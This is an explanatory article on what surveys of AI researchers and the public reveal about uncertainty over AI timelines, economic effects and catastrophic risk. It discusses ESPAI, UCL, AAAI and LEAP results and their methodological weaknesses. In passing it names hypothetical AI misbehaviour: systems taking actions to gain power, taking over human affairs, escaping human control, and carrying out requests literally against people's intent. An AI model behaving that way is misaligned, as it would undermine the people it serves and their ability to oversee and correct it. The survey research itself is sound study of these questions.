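# What surveys of AI researchers and the public show about the main uncertainties in AI's long-run impact

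## How a survey can show what is most uncertain

Surveys about the long-run impact of artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts and opinions about events that may be decades away, such as machines matching people at most kinds of work, or people losing control of AI. The respondents are usually AI researchers, economists, people with a record of accurate forecasting, or members of the public. Nobody can yet check most of the answers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) said their survey aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, and did not present the results as well-founded predictions.

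A survey of people's beliefs can still show what they are most unsure about. If experts are mainly unsure how fast AI will improve, it would make sense for a government to follow tests of new systems. If they are mainly unsure how capable AI would affect jobs, the government could focus more on wage and employment data.

### A chain of questions

A forecast of AI's impact usually joins several forecasts together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, complain that public debate runs together how far AI will advance, what the economy would do if it did, and which policies would then be best. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, separate the first existence of a capability from its everyday use, and both from its measurable effects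 on society. On their account a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The surveys cover five links in this chain:

1. Pace of capabilities: how soon will AI systems be able to do a given kind of work?
2. Spread through the economy: how quickly will firms and households put them to use?
3. Effects on work and wealth: what will happen to growth, employment and inequality?
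4. Safety and control: will advanced systems do what people intend, and can people stop them if they do not?
5. Overall result: will all this be good for humanity?

The order is loose because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a dangerous capability can do harm before most firms have adopted AI. They also think differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates, though people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions.

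### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose ten economists forecast an economy's growth rate twenty years from now. The five in group A make the same best guess, but each admits it could be far from the true rate. The five in group B make different guesses, and each is almost sure of being right.

| | Best guesses (% growth) | Range that each person thinks 80% likely | Median | Standard deviation of the pooled forecasts |
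|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | best guess ± 2.6 points | 3 | 2 points |
| Group B | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | best guess ± 0.1 points | 3 | 2 points |

The median, or middle answer, is 3% in both groups. The standard deviation of everyone's pooled forecasts, which measures how far values typically lie from their average, is also the same. But in group A all of this spread is within-person uncertainty, meaning how unsure each respondent is, as shown by the width of the range they give. In group B nearly all of it is between-person disagreement, meaning how far respondents' best guesses differ. Members of group A already agree with one another, so they need new evidence. In group B at most one person can be right, so at least four are overconfident, and it would be worth finding out what each of them believes that the others do not.

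In real surveys, answers vary both because respondents disagree with each other and because each respondent is uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation among its 339 experts to each source. Karger and colleagues, who asked different questions of different respondents, attribute around 80% of the variation to individual economists' uncertainty.

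Published results often give the median together with the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast of 2.5% for annual US growth in the years to 2030, with an interquartile range of 2.0 to 3.0%. That range measures how far the economists' best guesses differ, not how uncertain each economist is. Each economist's uncertainty shows in two other figures they gave, a low one with a 10% chance that growth would fall below it and a high one with a 10% chance that growth would exceed it. The median low figure was 1.0% and the median high figure was 4.0%. If the typical economist's probabilities follow a bell curve, the middle half of that curve spans about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the middle half of the best guesses.

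Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting both experts' uncertainty and the disagreement among them. In a reanalysis of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median expert is uncertain, giving a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts also disagree with one another, with the middle half putting the chance for 2048 between 1% and 60%.

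### Three ways to find the main source of doubt

The simplest method is to ask respondents what is most uncertain. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists a similar questionnaire, which aimed to learn which AI catastrophe scenarios 75 safety and governance researchers found most likely, rather than how likely any catastrophe was. Direct questions need no arithmetic, but people may name whatever their profession is discussing, and may be wrong about what would change their own minds.

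A second method uses conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for growth forecasts under each. The economists' median forecast rose from 2.0% in the slow scenario to 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one, so the pace of AI mattered to their view of growth.

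The same technique can test whether a question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's forecast or narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. A question can be a poor crux even if one answer would change a forecast greatly, because that answer may be very unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and would move to 15% after a bad result in a safety test and to 5% after a good one. If both results are equally likely, the expected movement is five points. A result in another test might move the same person to 60%, but if that result has only a 1% chance, the expected movement from that test is about one point.

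In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about that risk looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their views. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability are staples of public debate, but they did not seem to be strong cruxes. The worried group's best questions tended to concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

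The third method, variance decomposition, divides the total spread of forecasts into parts with different sources. Karger and colleagues divided the spread by scenario and by person, and concluded that economists disagree mainly about what AI of a given capability would do to the economy, and much less about how fast that AI will arrive.

These methods can give different results even for one person. An imaginary economist, for example, sees a 10% chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of two percentage points in either case. Because rapid progress is unlikely, uncertainty about the pace of AI contributes only 1.44 of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 5.44, or about a quarter. The rest is uncertainty about growth that would remain even if the economist knew how AI had turned out. Yet the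 economist may well name the pace of AI as the main uncertainty, and the four-point gap between the conditional forecasts seems to support that answer. A survey of a hundred economists with exactly these beliefs would find no disagreement, even though pace would still make up about a quarter of each one's uncertainty.

The largest source of uncertainty also depends on the outcome being forecast. A question that barely changes growth forecasts for 2030 could be the main source of uncertainty in forecasts of human extinction by 2100. No calculation can isolate a source of uncertainty that the questionnaire didn't separate from the others.

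### When the wording changes the answer

All three methods assume that the answers reflect what people think about AI. Sometimes they partly reflect the question. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented, when the matter asked about is the same or nearly so. (A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, notes that psychologists seem to use the term more narrowly, for presenting the same information as positive or negative.)

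Researchers look for framing effects with a split-sample test, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a wide gap between the groups in a large sample is hard to explain by anything except the wording. The 2023 survey that Adamczewski reanalysed used this method to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median was 20 years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 20 years, and their median was 30%, when it should have been close to 50% if wording made no difference.

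### From Michie's poll to today's panels

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists took part in a poll that Donald Michie, a prominent AI researcher, published the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between expecting human-level machine intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. The poll therefore already covered the first and fourth links of the chain. Little is known about its method, including whether Michie ran it. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, but suggests that respondents may have had only five options, so someone who expected human-level machine intelligence in 35 years might have chosen 50.

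The poll was taken during a brief burst of interest in the consequences of AI. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a study of the period, describes a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972 where Michie and nine others discussed threats to humanity from machine intelligence and put off acting on them. In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) studied possible applications of AI and their effects using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in repeated rounds.

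The next poll on Müller and Bostrom's list of notable predecessors took place in 2006, at a Dartmouth College event marking fifty years since the 1956 workshop at which AI research began. One question for the audience was how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Questionnaires at later conferences drew 21 respondents in 2009 and 35 in 2011.

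Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample, so in 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Like the later surveys, theirs asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but it used a less demanding definition, a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only 4% said that the chance would never reach 50%. These results differ sharply from the Dartmouth vote, but the audiences also differed, and doing most jobs is easier than simulating every aspect of intelligence. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could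 enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean.

Respondents were also asked how likely it was that, once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. The most cited authors put the probability at 50% and the AGI participants at 90%, although every group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050. On the long-run impact, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 8% among the most cited authors and 24% among the AGI participants. The groups therefore appeared to agree more on when HLMI would arrive than on what would follow, though individuals within them differed widely on dates.

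Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't, may have skewed these results. The overall response rate was 31%, ranging from 10% in the Greek association to 65% among the AGI participants, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave the earliest median date. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and obtained three more answers. These answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to settle the question.

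Some later surveys have questioned more people or returned to the same people repeatedly, while others have questioned each respondent in more depth. AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, reaching 2,778 researchers in the last round. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people every month. Müller and Bostrom had told their respondents that the form would take a few minutes, but Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. After contacting 4,866 experts, Karger's team had a final sample of 69 economists and 52 AI specialists.

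## One-off questionnaires of AI researchers

The best-known questionnaire of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, reports the second and third rounds, which drew 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A fourth round took place in 2024. Grace (2025) described its results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

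O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a larger study from University College London (UCL). They chose not to ask for forecasts.

All of these answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. ESPAI's latest published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. Forecasts of dates and opinions about what current methods can do are the results most likely to have changed since then.

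| | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 | UCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| People invited | A random half of the authors at two leading conferences in 2021 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 (18,459 working addresses) | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted on the online archive arXiv since 2020 |
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 | 4,260 analysed |
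| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed |

For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to every author they could trace from five conferences and a journal. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so some results come from about 650 answers and others from more than 2,700. Authors from the two conferences used in 2022 gave answers similar to those of the full 2023 sample, which makes the rounds easier to compare.

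### Hope and fear in the same people

In one question, ESPAI asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because respondents could spread their percentages across outcomes, the answers show each person's uncertainty as well as disagreement between people.

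Most respondents spread their probabilities across good and bad outcomes. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The figures for optimists imply that about a third of all respondents expected good outcomes on balance but saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. AI Impacts concluded that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists" about advanced AI.

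Respondents also disagreed with one another about the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

It is harder to tell what respondents were unsure about. They were told to assume HLMI, so their answers leave out any doubt about whether it will arrive. But doubts about safety, misuse, politics and the distribution of wealth could all have affected the same five numbers. Grace accepts that it is unclear which disasters respondents had in mind, and notes that some wrote in dangers other than extinction.

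A comparison of the three published rounds gives a hint about the role of pace.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI hardly moved, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved. The date then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, while the median probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes stayed the same. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers as a group seem to have revised their views on the speed of AI and on its value fairly independently. This is only weak evidence, because each round had different respondents and because people told to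 assume HLMI have less reason to think about its date. The date also depends heavily on the wording. Respondents gave full automation of labour, a very similar milestone, a 50% chance by 2116.

Other ESPAI answers show that respondents were also uncertain about technical questions. Grace's team asked them about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The team also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and at most 55% of respondents answered "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait. The only trait the median respondent rated below an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which features in a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction.

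They were less divided about the near future. About 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading system in 2028 could learn the true reasons for its choices.

Respondents read a summary of a safety concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI system may carry out a request literally and produce a result nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Overall, respondents did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. However, 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

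### Concerns, speed and the causes of progress

Grace's team asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table gives the five that most people rated as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
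| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Each of the eleven scenarios drew at least "substantial" concern from more than 30% of respondents. The ranking doesn't show which scenarios are most uncertain, because a researcher who is certain that AI will fill the internet with false stories might still call this an extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons.

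Respondents split much more evenly on which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Some 35% chose a slower rate (5% "much slower"), 27% the current one and 39% a faster one (16% "much faster"). So researchers who agreed on how fast AI would advance could still disagree about whether that speed was good. An average would hide this disagreement because it would fall close to "current speed".

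Respondents also estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if there had been only half as much research effort, funding, work on training data or progress in algorithms, or if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. They thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, although all five inputs seemed substantial. If they are right, the price of computing should be especially useful for predicting the pace of AI. But the estimates for every input varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. The question also covered a decade that ended in 2023, and the mix of causes may have changed since then.

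### A survey without forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged access to the future, and that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". They also think ESPAI's extinction questions leave no room for people who see the risks differently.

The complaint about uncertainty applies more to the news coverage of ESPAI than to the survey. A headline about a 5% chance of extinction leaves out a great deal, but a respondent who divides 100% among five outcomes reveals more about their uncertainty than one who ticks "agree" or "disagree", as many of the UCL questions required. The complaint about diversity is stronger, because ESPAI's respondents mostly rated dangers that Grace's team had chosen, and only 115 people added one of their own.

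The UCL team instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it.

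The figure for existential risk is small partly because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, close to the share for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine related categories when they discuss misuse, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about use are still much more common than worries in the other three categories combined, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of 25% with 3% would suggest.

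These results don't contradict ESPAI, because the two teams asked about different things. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near-certainty of mass disinformation might reasonably name disinformation as the greater worry. ESPAI's own respondents put false information at the top of their list of worries.

In other ways the two samples look alike. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. The researchers were considerably more hopeful about the benefits than the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey in which Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both as high, and only 20.6% were simply positive. Bao's team used a different method from ESPAI's but found a similar mixture of hope and fear. Respondents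 who see both as high aren't necessarily uncertain, though, since a person can be sure that AI will do both great good and great harm.

The UCL questionnaire also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI) but did not define the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This result conflicts somewhat with the idea that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology, although some respondents may have taken AGI to mean something fairly modest.

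Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expectations about how far AI will advance are therefore related to what people fear, but only loosely, since few respondents in either group named existential risk or alignment.

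The UCL team also conclude, in a passage that Tech Brew (2025) quoted, that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than others. Their evidence is thin. The wide range of worries shows that researchers differ from one another, but doesn't show how unsure each of them is. The survey also did not include the technology leaders and commentators with whom the team contrast researchers.

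### Doubts about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly about the limits of today's techniques. It collected 475 responses from its community for a report (AAAI, 2025) that a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Two thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research group. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

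According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

The 76% figure is weaker evidence of long timelines than it may appear. It concerns only one route to AGI, scaling up current approaches, so a respondent who expected a new training method to produce AGI within five years could have given the same answer as one who expected no AGI for a century. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, and respondents had in mind the methods of early 2025 or before. "Unlikely" is vague too. In one ESPAI question it meant a probability of 10 to 40%, and anyone who used it that way for AGI left open a considerable chance that scaling would work.

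There is also some doubt about whom the figure represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The panel warns of the resulting bias in its chapter on embodied AI. Those who answered the questions on AGI may well have held stronger views about it than those who skipped them.

Scepticism about what AI could do also appeared in the first ESPAI, in 2016. In that survey, 118 respondents answered a multiple-choice question on how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. They could then describe the most important misunderstandings, and Grace (2017) sorted the 74 replies into groups.

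Grace thought three of these groups expressed much the same view. In these respondents' view, current systems looked impressive in a few demonstrations, but those demonstrations covered a large part of what the systems could do. The systems needed very well-specified problems and often failed when a task changed slightly. The respondents also thought human-level AI was extremely far away, because nobody knew how to make a general AI. Other replies concerned unemployment, or the idea of AI ruling or fighting people.

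This is the closest any of these questionnaires comes to asking researchers where they disagree with people who are more worried. They answered mainly about capabilities, the first step from AI progress to its overall result. Grace tentatively concluded from their answer that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. But she also suspected that the respondents had misdiagnosed the disagreement. Her impression was that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, and therefore suppose that worried people must expect it soon.

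If Grace was right, the two sides disagreed less about when dangerous AI would arrive than about whether to prepare for it early. The later answers on Russell's problem are consistent with this, since respondents called it important and difficult but not more valuable to work on now. In 2023, 55% still attributed concerns about AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings. The written replies, however, are poor evidence of what researchers would say today, because they are a decade old and describe systems that could barely cope with a slightly altered task.

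### Is ESPAI tilted towards alarm?

After AI Impacts released the 2023 results, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism from researchers who thought the survey was biased, some of whom pointed to its funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has received money from other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival.

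Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can't check this argument about motives. A better defence is that the team registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance and released the full questionnaire and anonymised answers, so anyone who suspects a slanted calculation can redo it. But this openness doesn't prevent bias in the choice of questions, where a funder's interests would be most likely to matter.

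Some researchers objected to that choice of topic. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on its panel, read the questions and declined to answer them. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some made respondents assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

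Dietterich has a point about the assumption. The 5% median for an extremely bad outcome is conditional on HLMI existing, and people who doubt that it ever will would put the overall risk lower. But ESPAI also included three versions of a question about extinction or similar disempowerment without that assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, since Grace herself says respondents may have imagined quite different disasters. She told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should cover this. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody reads the result as a careful analysis of the risk.

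Self-selection is the most serious criticism, because 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and guessed that the survey would attract junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard". She also noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace's team can largely rule out one form of this bias, in which unconcerned people quit when they reached the questions on extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing, but they could have seen at most its first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction.

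The team also looked up public information on samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right that the sample leans towards junior people. The effect on the results seems small. Some 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations, though the share was 48% among people with twenty or more years in their field. Researchers in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave extinction a higher median probability, 10% instead of 5%, so having too few of them would make the results look less alarming.

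Grace's best evidence that safety campaigners alone did not produce the median risk estimate comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% said they had thought about it "a great deal".

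These checks do not show what the non-respondents believed. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5%. A gap of that size is easy to imagine, but it would have to be much larger for such concern to be rare. For the share among everyone contacted to fall to a quarter, only about 19% of non-respondents could hold this view. Grace invited non-respondents to the 2024 round to explain why they had not taken part, but only twelve did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down.

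Surveys by other teams also suggest that the concern is widespread but that its exact level is uncertain. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first ESPAI. Of the 2,652 researchers contacted, 524 responded, and the median respondent gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

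## Panels that question the same experts repeatedly

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of that shift came from researchers changing their minds. A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, which lets researchers distinguish changes of opinion from differences in who responded.

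The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, panellists receive five or six questions, usually on one theme. The institute repeats some questions after about a year. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the fourth wave, which covered the use of AI in AI research because some experts believe that AI systems that improve AI could set off an explosion of capabilities.

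At launch the panel had 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters also took part. These are people with a record of very accurate forecasts, mostly in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. A further 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

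The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 280 (7%) of the 4,013 people on the institute's full list completed a survey, and that other participants came from colleagues' recommendations. The share of people with ties to effective altruism rose from 14% of those first invited to 28% of respondents, while the share of staff from the top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. The researchers therefore gave more weight to under-represented groups, which left the typical median forecast unchanged. Weighting cannot correct the results if, say, the laboratory staff who took part think differently from those who refused.

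Unlike ESPAI, LEAP pays prizes for accuracy. Each question comes with background data and a rule for deciding the answer later, and some answers are already known. For probabilities, the institute uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A person who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. The scoring rules are "proper", so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

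### Half doubt, half disagreement

For most quantities, LEAP asks for three numbers. One question concerns the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Each expert gives a median forecast, a low figure with a 25% chance that the true share will be below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the share will be above it. The researchers then divide the variation in three steps:

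1. They fit a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers. For a percentage, which has a minimum and a maximum, they use a beta distribution. For a quantity with only one limit, such as dollars invested, they use a gamma distribution.
2. They combine everyone's curves into one pooled distribution.
3. They split the variance of that distribution with the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

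The first term on the right is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement. For work hours in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, and the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. The researchers attribute 53% of this variance to within-person uncertainty and 47% to disagreement. The square roots of these two parts give standard deviations of roughly 16 points for an expert's own forecast and about 15 points for the experts' means around their average.

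Across all the questions of this kind in the first three waves, individuals' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up 51%. Among the public, individuals' own uncertainty made up only 37%. The balance does not shift consistently as the forecast date gets further away. The share due to experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030 in forecasts of work hours, but rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040 in forecasts of sales of drugs discovered with AI.

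The even split comes only from forecasts of things like mathematics test scores, self-driving taxi trips, electricity use and private investment, none of which concerns safety or whether AI will be good for humanity. The calculation excludes questions that ask for a single probability, because one probability has no range around it. It also relies on a guess about the shape of each curve beyond the low and high figures, which matters because variance is very sensitive to extreme values. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, as overconfident people do, the calculation understates how uncertain they should be.

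The experts' disagreement does not seem to depend on their profession. The study compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the study could easily have missed modest differences, but it gives little support to the common idea that economists are more sceptical about AI progress than industry staff.

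### What the panellists write

Panellists explain each forecast in writing. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The researchers compared the explanations behind high and low forecasts.

| Subject | Reasons to expect a large change | Reasons to expect a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities by 2030 | More computing power and data have brought steady gains, and AI may begin to improve itself | Language models need a new basic design, and energy and good training data are scarce |
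| The hardest mathematics | Models have won olympiad gold medals, and proofs are easy to check | Famous open problems need new concepts, and models only apply known techniques |
| Self-driving taxis | Waymo, the main operator, more than doubles its trips each year and learns from them | Each city needs its own adjustments, and companies have overpromised before |
| New drugs | AI speeds up design and testing, and its drugs do well in first-stage trials | Approval takes years, and later trials go no faster |
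| Office jobs | The work consists largely of language and data, which AI handles well | Earlier technologies changed jobs more than they destroyed them |
| Society by 2040 | AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did | Other parts of the economy will hold it back, and computers took about 25 years to have their effect |

These reasons mainly concern the first two links in the chain, how fast AI capabilities advance and how they spread through the economy. Some sceptics doubt that AI will become very capable soon, while others expect slow change even if it does. One of them argued that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it speeds up, just as a jam in the Suez Canal would cost more if world shipping grew.

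Panellists rarely mention safety, but the first three waves included few questions that would have prompted them to. Their reasons cannot be ranked, because the researchers describe most of them as "common" or held by "many" and give no counts, though they call robotics the strongest point of consensus among the limitations. The researchers also award prizes for good explanations, which may encourage panellists to write the most impressive argument for a forecast even if the forecast rests mainly on intuition.

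Some panellists drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One wrote that AI's record since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Another few years of similar progress might not bring their views any closer.

In other cases they seem to have disagreed about what the question meant. When the institute asked whether AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040, a quarter of experts put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. High forecasters tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while low forecasters wanted a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without it. Many low forecasters also doubted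 that language models were creative enough. That doubt now looks weaker, because in September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution that AI agents had found to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

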